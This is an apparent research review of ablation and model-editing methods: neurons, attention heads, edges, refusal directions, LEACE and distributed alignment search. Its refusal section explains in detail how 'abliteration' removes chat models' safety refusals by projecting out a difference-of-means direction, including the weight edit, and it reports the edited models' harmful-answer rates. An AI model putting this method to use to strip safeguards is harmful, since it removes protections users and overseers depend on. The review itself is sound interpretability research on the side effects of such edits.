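Neurons are much smaller than heads, so ablating one removes less of the model. Ait Hou and Hwa found that many apparently polysemantic neurons detect a word form, and they also tested how ablation affects the two senses of an ambiguous word. They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two senses differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if it was active for both and the difference was less than half a standard deviation. Fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective.

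GPT-2 normally favored words that fit the correct sense of an ambiguous word 73% of the time. Mean-ablating sense-selective neurons at the ambiguous word's position, in all layers at once, lowered this rate by 8 percentage points. Doing the same to sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point.

A second experiment covered 53 words and measured perplexity separately for each sense. Ablating neurons selective for sense B raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by only 0.10 on the others. Ablating neurons selective for sense A raised it by 0.55 on sense-A sentences and lowered it by 0.10 on the others. The sense-A result is weaker because ablating the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity on sense-A sentences by 0.64, a larger change than the targeted ablation produced.

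The choice of neurons affects how selectively ablation damages one sense of a word. Ablating sense-blind neurons for the word "match" in one layer damaged both senses about equally, while ablating sense-selective neurons was 5.5 times as targeted. But the advantage may shrink with scale. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating sense-blind or random ones. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the factor was 1.2 to 2.1. The experiments also compare only the two senses of one word, so they wouldn't detect an unrelated second function that a neuron selective for the financial sense of "bank" could have.

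*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar result for attention heads in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Ablating heads that help identify a word's sense hurt performance more than ablating comparison heads. In the smaller model, one head mattered earlier in training and another later, which suggests their functions may overlap. If two heads can perform the same function, the drop in performance from ablating either one alone understates what both contribute.

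### Cutting connections between components

Ablating a head removes its output from the input of every later component. Targeted edge ablation removes it from the input of only one chosen component, so a head could stop contributing to toxic text along that path but keep its other functions along the rest.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried this on GPT-2 small. They wrote the model as a graph of 158 nodes (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output) with 11,611 edges between them. Each edge received a trainable weight w between 0 and 1, and the reader at its end received

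w·v + (1 − w)·μ,

where v is the actual output of the earlier component and μ is the substitute value. Training favored low loss on ordinary text, high loss on toxic text and few ablated edges. At the end, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1. One run used zeros as the substitute and cut 12 edges, and another used means and cut 84.

The effect was measured with a toxicity classifier, which scored the models' continuations of toxic prompts from 0 to 1. The worst prompts are those for which the original model's continuation scored above 0.9.

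| | Toxicity | Toxicity, worst prompts | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |

Cutting 12 edges lowered average toxicity by 28%, and cutting 84 lowered it by 38%. Neither did much damage to the model's performance on ordinary text. With 84 edges cut, the model even had a lower loss on ordinary text than the original, perhaps because training the mask rewarded low loss on such text.

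Fine-tuning removed 98% of the toxicity, but it made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text that follows toxic text (last column). It caused no apparent harm on ordinary text alone. Testing ordinary text after toxic text was a good control, because an edit against toxicity is likely to break nearby behaviors such as staying coherent after a toxic prompt.

The methods removed such different amounts of toxicity that the table can't show which would be more selective if they removed the same amount. Li and colleagues also compared edge ablation with training methods, not with ablating the same heads entirely, so their results don't show how much it helped to cut edges instead of whole heads. The removal was also far from complete, since the edited models produced less toxic text but could still predict it about as well as before. Loss on toxic text rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with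 12 edges cut, and fell slightly, to 4.895, with 84 cut.

### An implementation error and matched controls

Some published head ablations may not have removed a head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code for GPT-2 small that zeroes numbers at the wrong point in the computation. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The model joins the heads' outputs into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection, which gives another 768 numbers for the residual stream. Zeroing the first 64 numbers before the projection removes the first head. The faulty code zeroes 64 numbers after the projection has mixed the heads together, so it removes part of every head's contribution. Both vectors have the same length, so the code runs without an error message.

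Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce one number, a and b, and the projection turns these into (a + b, a − b). Removing the first head before the projection sets a to zero and gives (b, −b). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, a − b), which still contains a and has lost part of b. The faulty code, which zeroes after the projection, in effect removes an arbitrary subspace from the layer's attention output.

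Huang compared the faulty and correct ablations on a task in which the model has to complete a repeated list of four words. Across all 144 heads, the effects of the two ablations had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. To catch the mistake, one can simply check that the code changes only the chosen head's numbers in the vector that enters the projection.

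Even a correct ablation needs matched controls to show whether the chosen heads matter more than others. Huang selected five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads.

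The selected heads therefore did affect copying, but the evidence that the effect was specific to copying was weak. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by only 0.139 nats, which implies that ablating them also worsened arithmetic performance by about 0.273 nats. Random sets of heads produced a difference at least this large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078, and a larger repeat gave a p-value of 0.274. In DistilGPT2, however, the effect did appear specific.

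A poor choice of metric can make an ablation look selective. In the same experiment, GPT-2 small answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly before the ablation, so its accuracy could not fall, and measuring only accuracy would have shown no damage to arithmetic. Control tasks on which a model already performs close to chance have much the same problem.

One random control set is not always enough. In Pythia 1B, Xu ablated a random set of heads from the same layers as a larger set of induction-related heads, and induction accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight more random draws gave results between 0.65% and 28.30%. With that much variation, a single draw could make the selected heads look highly specific or unremarkable.

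The value that replaces an ablated component's output can also affect the comparison. *Thinking Sparks!* used zeros in its main experiments, as a deliberately aggressive test of removal, because mean ablation had barely distinguished one group of heads from another in a pilot test. Using zeros makes differences easier to detect, but may also cause some of them.

Ablation can also improve performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal raises a model's score, then tested each set on new examples. Scores rose in all 12 combinations of three models and four tasks, with gains from about 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, went from 70.4% to 83.5%.

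Nguyen and colleagues offer one possible explanation, which they prove in a toy attention model. Two tasks share an input U. The correct output doesn't depend on U in the first task and is a times U in the second. A model trained equally on both multiplies U by a/2, which gives a squared error of a²/4 on each task. Training also tends to concentrate this use of U in particular heads. Deleting those heads eliminates the error on the first task but quadruples it on the second, to a². It is unknown whether this happens in real language models. If it does, averaging over control tasks will understate the damage, because gains on some tasks will cancel losses on others.

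## How selective is removing the refusal direction?

When researchers remove refusal by directional ablation instead of deleting heads, scores on general benchmarks barely change. More specific tests have revealed larger side effects, some in tasks where the model never refuses.

### Finding the direction and removing it

Researchers usually find the direction by taking a difference of means. They run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record an activation for each, and average the two sets separately. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

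r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

Properties that vary in the same way within both sets, such as the length of the request, tend to cancel out. Anything that systematically separates the sets remains, including the model's tendency to refuse and the subject matter of harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that the vector they call the refusal direction could instead represent a concept such as "harm" or "danger". If it does, removing it could affect how a model judges danger in general.

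Directional ablation then applies the same projection as before, with r as the direction:

x′ = x − r(r·x).

An edit to the weights can have exactly the same effect. Each component that writes to the residual stream ends with a matrix W, which turns the component's internal values a into the vector Wa. Projecting r out of that vector gives

Wa − r(r·Wa) = (W − r rᵀW)a,

where r rᵀ is the matrix that projects a vector onto r. Replacing W with W − r rᵀW therefore does the projection once and for all. If every matrix that writes to the stream has this form, along with the embeddings and any constant terms, no part of the model can write along r. Side effects measured with either version therefore apply to the other. Models edited in this way circulate publicly, and their makers often call the edit "abliteration".

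### What general benchmarks show

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and removing one direction greatly reduced refusal. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga and responded that yoga could be dangerous.

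To measure side effects, they compared the original and edited models on four benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, ARC contains school science questions, GSM8K contains math problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common false answers. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family.

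| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The first three columns show no consistent loss. Of the 13 models, only Qwen 7B and Yi 34B had a general benchmark score outside the 99% confidence interval of the original. TruthfulQA scores, however, fell consistently.

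Some of that fall in TruthfulQA scores may come from removing refusal itself rather than from a side effect. That benchmark has questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that chat models refuse to discuss. Scores also fall when developers remove refusal by further training, so the drop isn't unique to directional ablation. But a user who wants a model that never refuses presumably still wants it to reject conspiracy theories.

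The edit's effectiveness at removing refusals varied far more between models than these losses did. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, with each model's default instructions in place, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4.4% and the edited Qwen 72B to 78.0%, yet their TruthfulQA scores fell by similar amounts (1.0 and 1.4 points, respectively). The table therefore compares losses across models in which the edit was not equally effective.

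The side effects also depend on which direction is removed. Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and picked one partly because removing it changed little else, so their results describe a good candidate rather than a typical one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report that most difference-of-means candidates had excessive side effects in many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family.

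They also trained a direction instead of computing it from averages. Part of the training objective penalized changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. Removing the trained direction was about as effective against refusal as removing the difference of means, but it did less damage on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Original score | Loss, difference of means | Loss, trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
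| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The trained direction reduced the loss by 40% on average. Removing refusal evidently did not require that part of the loss, because the trained direction removed about as much refusal without it. The remaining losses of 1.8 to 4.4 points could come from an overlap between refusal and truthfulness, or from imperfections in the trained direction.

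### Side effects that benchmarks miss

MMLU and GSM8K measure whether a model can find a correct answer, so they would not detect a change in how cautious or optimistic the model is when no answer is clearly correct. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such a change in stock forecasts.

Fafuła tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and a publicly available edited version of each. Each model read identical reports and debates about a company and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the coming weeks. The test covered 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, with five forecasts per company per week, giving 5,400 forecasts per model and 21,600 in total. The original models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. Weekly price movements are also close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two models is more likely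 to reflect a tendency to favor one answer than a difference in skill.

The edited models predicted a rise more often than the unedited ones, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both versions of each model saw the same evidence, so the fact that the market rose over most of the period doesn't explain the difference. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

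Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. The Gemma change is small on average, but the share of its forecasts with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. Editing also reduced how often Qwen chose the shortest forecasting period, one week, from about 95% of the time to about 55%.

Both edited models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to argue against their own forecast. The rate fell from 3.68 to 2.73 per 100 words in Gemma and from 3.46 to 1.29 in Qwen. This result is more tentative than the one on optimism because the word list was compiled after the data were collected, whereas Fafuła had predicted the optimism result in a registered plan. A planned test of whether the edited models gave fewer very low confidence ratings was essentially uninformative, since no model gave such ratings often.

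General damage is an unlikely explanation. All four models produced correctly formatted answers every time, and the two Qwen models did equally well on every instruction-following check. The edited Gemma did worse on one check, with 85% of its answers naming a specific price or event that would change its forecast, down from 95%.

The evidence is weakest on whether removing the refusal direction itself caused these shifts. One person made both edited models and has not fully published the procedure, and Fafuła did not compare them with models that had a random direction removed. The forecasts also came from a single task, in Polish, with the models playing the role of a research director. The results show that two popular edited models make different decisions from the originals, and that the differences are not the same in both families, but they don't establish that subtracting one vector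 is the whole cause.

Comparisons like this are easy to get wrong. In an earlier pilot, Fafuła compared versions compressed with different software and found an apparent loss of doubt, part of which reversed with uncompressed models. In the main experiment, the edited Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template.

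Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, did include random directions. They studied whether a model can tell that someone else wrote the opening words of one of its answers. After each answer, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that. They scored the model by taking the share of normal answers it claimed as intended and subtracting the share of manipulated answers it claimed as intended, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would score zero.

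Before any edit, the largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, in Qwen3-14B. Removing the refusal direction brought the gap to within 6 points of zero in all six edited models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the original in every model, so someone who checked only MMLU would have missed this side effect.

This ability is closely related to refusal, so its loss is less surprising than a change in stock forecasts. When models disowned an answer, they often cited policy or safety. Policy violations made up 51.1% of the reasons Llama models gave, and failures of safety protocols made up 53.1% of the reasons Gemma models gave. Qwen models more often simply denied intending the answer.

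Removing random directions also closed part of the gap in the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it closed about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The difference between the two interventions was clearest in Gemma-3-27B, where the gap averaged 17.6 points after removing random directions, close to the original, and 2.4 points after removing the refusal direction. By the k/d estimate, removing a random direction from a space of several thousand dimensions removes a negligible share of any feature, but evidently it can still disturb some behaviors, at least when the projection applies throughout the model. Without this control, Nguyen and colleagues would have attributed too much of the loss to refusal.

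### What to leave in place of the removed coordinate

The edit sets the coordinate along the refusal direction to zero, which may be far from its usual value on harmless inputs. This shift could affect tasks that don't involve refusal, but it is unknown whether it contributed to the optimism in the stock forecasts. Another possible explanation is that the refusal direction overlaps with a direction for optimism or caution, and Fafuła suggests measuring that overlap in each model.

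*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposes the correction described earlier and sets the added constant m to the average for harmless requests, r·μ_harmless. Because m is the same for every input, it restores no information about whether a request is harmful. The full method can also add a chosen multiple of the difference between the harmful and harmless means, which sets the behavior to a level between absent and present.

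The paper tested the method on ten models. The benefit was clearest in a recurrent network, not a transformer, which produced nonsense after plain projection but coherent text with the correction. In Llama 3 8B, the method controlled refusal more uniformly across prompts than adding a multiple of the direction did, but the same setting still affected refusal somewhat differently for harmful and harmless requests. Either the direction was imperfect or the projection had not erased everything relevant. The main experiments measured refusal, so they don't show whether the correction also prevents subtler side effects like those in the stock forecasts.

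LEACE, the least-squares method from the part-of-speech experiments, makes a different choice. Its goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited activations better than a constant guess can. When the concept has two values, such as harmful and harmless, this amounts to giving both groups the same average activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE then removes at most one direction, once the coordinates have been rescaled to equal variance and no correlation. Writing δ for the difference of means before scaling, μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the formula becomes

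x′ = x − (u·(x − μ))δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ).

(This assumes that Σ has an inverse.) So LEACE subtracts along the same difference of means as plain directional ablation, but its u gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons.

All three methods make the two groups' averages equal, but at different values. If harmful requests average 10 along r and harmless ones average 6, as in the earlier example, plain projection moves both averages to 0 and the harmless-centered version moves both to 6. LEACE moves both to 8 if the groups are the same size.

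In preliminary tests on refusal, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* found that more elaborate erasure methods such as LEACE did not make control more uniform and often made it worse, even though LEACE makes the smallest average change to the activations that achieves its goal. A possible reason is that the overall mean leaves a half-triggered value on every input. This matters less for a concept like part of speech, which has no natural "off" state. LEACE also requires an estimate of Σ, which has millions of entries in a large model and is hard to estimate from a small set of requests.

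An even smaller change is possible if the label of every input is known. *LEACE* gives a formula for this case, and with two groups, it shifts each group by a fixed amount. In the example, every harmful input moves down by 2 and every harmless one moves up by 2. Variation within each group doesn't change, including variation along r. But someone would have to label each request as harmful or harmless before the model could process it, so the formula is mostly useful as a lower limit on how much an erasure has to change.

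### One refusal direction or several?

Chat models refuse dangerous requests, but also questions that are missing information, tasks beyond their abilities, and questions that assume they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 such categories in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters.

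In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions from safety-related categories were more similar to one another than to those for unclear or impossible requests. By the squared-cosine rule, removing one direction at the typical similarities removes 16% to 36% of another's squared length, so most of the other direction remains.

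Removing the safety direction sharply reduced both refusal of safety-related requests and mistaken refusal of harmless ones. But the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in four non-safety categories: incomplete questions, unanswerable ones, unsupported tasks, and questions that treat the model as human. This is a sign of good selectivity if the goal is to remove only safety refusals, but the removal is incomplete if refusal is considered one behavior.

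Another of their measurements is hard to reconcile with that account. On a combined pool of prompts that the original models had refused, removing the main safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together turned 70% to 87% into answers. Joad and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared core of refusal that no single category captures well. That is plausible, but the low figure for the safety direction makes it less certain exactly what share of refusal is left in each category.

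Adding the directions had a more uniform effect, since each of the 11 made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often as its strength increased. The wording of the refusals depended on which direction was added. The direction for questions that treat the model as human led to statements that it wasn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Each direction therefore seems to have one part that affects whether the model refuses and another that affects how it words the refusal.

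Cosine similarities between directions like these also depend on the comparison set. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed directions for pain and fear in 25 models. The average similarity between the two was 0.12 when they compared pain with a mixed set of controls that included fearful sentences, and 0.58 when they compared both pain and fear with neutral sentences. Most of the refusal categories share one set of harmless prompts, so the same average is subtracted from each of their means. This may make the directions look more alike than they would with separate comparison sets.

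Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions even within the refusal of harmful requests. They searched for concept cones, which are sets of directions of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero,

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. In two dimensions, a cone is a quarter of a plane, containing b₁, b₂ and everything between them. To count as a refusal cone, every direction inside it has to reduce refusal when subtracted and increase it when added. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Directions sampled from the larger cones were less reliable, and this decline was steeper in small models. That may be because a wider residual stream has room for more distinct directions. Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 dimensions and the 1.5-billion-parameter version has 1,536.

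The edit's effect on later layers may explain these results. If b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, removing b₁ from an activation leaves its component along b₂ unchanged at the point of the edit. But later layers compute their output from the altered activation, so what they write along b₂ can change, and the remaining signal may not be enough to keep the model refusing. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed either the difference-of-means direction or a trained direction perpendicular to it, the other became weaker in later layers.

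They therefore propose a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that came close to passing. Each new one had a weaker effect on refusal than the last, but removing several together had a larger effect than removing any one alone. They conclude that refusal depends on more than one mechanism. Training used the same target answers for all the directions, which may have made them more alike than necessary.

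A low cosine similarity between the refusal direction and a useful feature doesn't guarantee that removing the direction will leave the feature unharmed, because the removal can still affect the feature through later layers. If fully removing a behavior requires removing several directions, the developer will also remove more of everything that overlaps with them. Published side effects of removing one direction may therefore understate the side effects of removing the behavior completely.

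### Directions for other behaviors

The same mathematics works on behaviors that have little to do with harm. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B's responses to mildly awkward requests, which asked for the wrong tone or emphasis in an ordinary situation, such as a cheerful message to a grieving friend. The model replied to 42 of 100 requests with clarifying questions instead of an answer.

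Jalal-Kamali split the requests into halves, computed the difference of means between derailed and other cases on one half, and removed that direction while the model answered the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure. A panel of six language models labeled the answers.

| Derailed answers, out of 50 | First half tested | Second half tested |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 | 23 |
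| Direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

The efficacy was 57% in the first test and 78% in the second. In the first test, 14 answers stopped being derailed and two became derailed. In the second, 18 stopped being derailed and none became derailed. The random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 answers in the first test and 44 in the second, but it hardly changed how often the model derailed. This makes it a more convincing control than a random edit that left every answer identical.

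The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that both tests found much the same direction. A regularized estimate, which adds a penalty meant to limit overfitting, reached only 0.29. With 50 examples in 8,192 dimensions, the simple difference of means was more stable.

This experiment is good evidence that the direction matters for the behavior, but much weaker evidence that removing it is selective. Besides the derail rate, the only reported outcome is how many answers changed at all, and removing the fitted direction changed all of them. A classifier trained on the activations of a much smaller model, which had not produced any of the answers, could predict from the request alone whether the large model would derail, with 72% balanced accuracy, compared with 87% using the large model's own activations. The direction may therefore partly represent the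 ambiguity of the request, and removing it could make the model less likely to ask clarifying questions when it should.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ran a test with both related and unrelated controls. They found that several models confuse moral value with other kinds of value. When asked to rate grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. It also rated objects as less valuable when they appeared next to a harmful act.

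Cho and colleagues computed a direction v for moral value and applied a doubled projection, x′ = x − 2v(v·x), which reverses the coordinate along v instead of removing it. Plain projection had not reliably changed moral ratings. The doubled version lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Qwen's ratings of grammar and price became more accurate, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Its ratings of animal size, the temperature of US states and the wetness of weather did not change.

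The edit had side effects on the concepts most closely related to the target, though here they were improvements. Because the edit reverses the moral signal, these gains may come partly from pushing against the bias, so plain removal might not reproduce them.

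## Can distributed alignment search find a subspace that carries only the target?

A difference of means uses only a model's activations, so it doesn't test whether the direction affects the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, includes this test by training a subspace until swapping its contents between two inputs changes the output as a stated hypothesis predicts. DAS can find very small subspaces with large effects, but a large effect doesn't prove that the subspace carries only the target, or even that the unedited model uses it.

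### How the search works

Distributed alignment search starts with a causal hypothesis that the model computes some intermediate variable and that its output depends on this variable in a particular way. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a hypothesis about an unwanted shortcut. Drug names often end in a standard suffix that marks the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a family of antibiotics. Language models often describe invented drugs with such endings, like "dimicillin", as if they existed. The hypothesis was that an intermediate variable determines whether the model infers the class from the ending or rejects the name.

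The next step is to collect pairs of inputs. Each pair has a base, which the model answers, and a source, which supplies the replacement value. In the drug-name study, the two inputs were the same multiple-choice question with different invented names that shared an ending. OLMo-3 7B preferred the definition that fits the ending for one name and "non-existent drug" for the other. Mo and colleagues used each pair in both orders, swapping the base and source.

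Let h_b and h_s be the activations at the same layer in the base and source runs, and let P be a matrix with k columns, which are perpendicular unit vectors. The interchange is

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Multiplying the source activation minus the base activation by Pᵀ gives the difference's coordinates along the columns of P, and multiplying those coordinates by P turns them back into a vector. Adding this vector to the base activation replaces its coordinates along the columns of P with the source's and leaves its coordinates along every perpendicular direction unchanged.

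In the earlier two-neuron example, the unwanted feature A had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and feature B had (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the base contains two units of A and one of B, which gives the activation (2, 1), and the source contains three units of B and no A, which gives (2.4, −1.8). If A's direction is the only column of P, the interchange produces (0.8, −0.6), which contains no A and keeps the base's one unit of B instead of taking the source's three.

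Nobody knows the right column in advance, so P starts with random values. Training adjusts P, but not the model's weights, to bring the output after the interchange closer to the predicted output. The loss is often cross-entropy, which falls as the predicted token's probability rises. Mo and colleagues instead minimized the difference, measured by KL divergence, between the four answer probabilities after the interchange and those in the source run. They used a single column. A variant called Boundless DAS also learns how many columns to use.

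The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the model gives the predicted output after the swap. This is a form of efficacy, because it measures how well the intervention replaces the variable. A swap could score 100% and still change many things the test didn't cover.

### What to swap in when the goal is removal

DAS replaces a value and never deletes one, so using it for removal requires a source value that means "behavior absent". A researcher could take this value from a matched input each time, but would then need a second input for every prompt. The alternative is a fixed vector n, such as the average activation over inputs without the behavior:

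h′ = h − PPᵀ(h − n).

If n is zero, this edit is directional ablation extended to a subspace. If P has one column and n is the average over harmless requests, it is the corrected version of refusal ablation. But DAS trains P on swaps between real inputs, so a researcher would have to test separately whether the same subspace works when n is a constant.

In the drug-name study, the model already rejected some of the invented names, which provided a convenient source value. Swapping one direction had the strongest effect in layers 7 to 10 of the model's 32. At the peak, the swap removed about 85% of the divergence from the source's answer probabilities, but this was enough to change the top answer in only 45% of cases.

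Mo and colleagues also added and subtracted a large multiple of the direction on 150 new examples. As a result, 84% of the answers that had strongly favored the definition changed to "non-existent drug", and 76% of the strong rejections changed to the definition. A random direction had almost no effect. The average difference between the paired activations, which needs no training, changed 30% of the rejections.

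One direction therefore strongly controls these answers, but what it represents is less clear. The two names in each pair had the same ending but received different verdicts from the model, so the direction could carry a general judgment about whether a drug exists, which would affect much more than reliance on endings.

Mo and colleagues tested the direction only on invented names, not on real drugs, which would be the most important control. They classified 120 of the 653 real drugs in the multiple-choice task as ones the model recognized mainly from their endings. Even an edit that removed exactly the intended shortcut could make the model reject some of those drugs, because it would no longer rely on endings.

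### Testing what should stay the same

RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, includes this kind of control. It tests several attributes of the same thing, such as a city's language and other facts about it. For example, an intervention that gives Paris the language of Tokyo should make the model answer "Japanese" but still place Paris in France. RAVEL counts how often the output matches the intended answer, and its Disentangle score also rewards leaving the other attributes unchanged, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?*

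Copying the source's whole activation can change the target but also carries over the other attributes. MIB, a later benchmark that includes RAVEL's pairs, reports that this method fails completely on them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) says that MIB ranks DAS as the strongest method for locating a causal variable. That ranking doesn't show that the subspace DAS finds carries only the target, and the paper's own experiments include a case where it apparently doesn't.

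The study used short passages about two people. In one, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they", the second refers to a customer as "she", and the third mentions the technician again but leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun, which should be "they". A model that repeats the most recent pronoun will choose "she", and one that follows the stereotype that technicians are men will choose "he".

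Trinley and colleagues trained a separate subspace for each of these three mechanisms in six models, then tested every subspace on pairs meant to isolate a single mechanism. The table gives interchange accuracy on the pairs for the stereotype, the mechanism a developer might most want to remove.

| Model | Stereotype subspace | Correct-pronoun subspace | Recency subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
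| OLMo 2 1B | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In every model except Gemma, the subspace trained for the correct pronoun did about as well on the stereotype pairs as the stereotype's own subspace, or better. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two overlap, but similar scores are only indirect evidence of this, because two subspaces can have similar effects without containing similar directions. If they do overlap, replacing the stereotype would probably also disturb the model's memory that this technician is "they". The recency subspace did worse in all six models, so a developer could more plausibly remove the recency mechanism alone.

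Deleting heads wouldn't obviously separate the stereotype from the correct pronoun either. Trinley and colleagues argue that both mechanisms use the same few heads to retrieve a pronoun attached to the occupation. In OLMo 2 1B, zeroing 11 of these heads lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while zeroing 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. Deleting a single head was sometimes enough to counter recency. In Qwen 2.5 7B, zeroing one head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, though on only 50 examples.

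### Can a swap activate an unused pathway?

A subspace can also have the intended effect without carrying the signal that the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The network just copies its input to its output through h₃. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

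For a base with x = 3 and a source with x = 5, the hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), and the outputs are 3 and 5. Swapping h₃ gives (3, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone leaves the output at 3.

We now swap along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected unit and the dormant one. The difference between the states is (2, 0, 2), and its projection onto v is (1, 1, 0). The base state becomes (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Swapping h₃ gives the same output, but here h₃ keeps its old value. The difference in h₁ determines the size of the swap, and the change in h₂ affects the output.

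Directional ablation along v would look equally successful. It turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is always −x + x = 0. The edit leaves the signal in h₃ intact and cancels it by adding an opposite signal through h₂. A later change that returned h₂ to zero would restore the original output.

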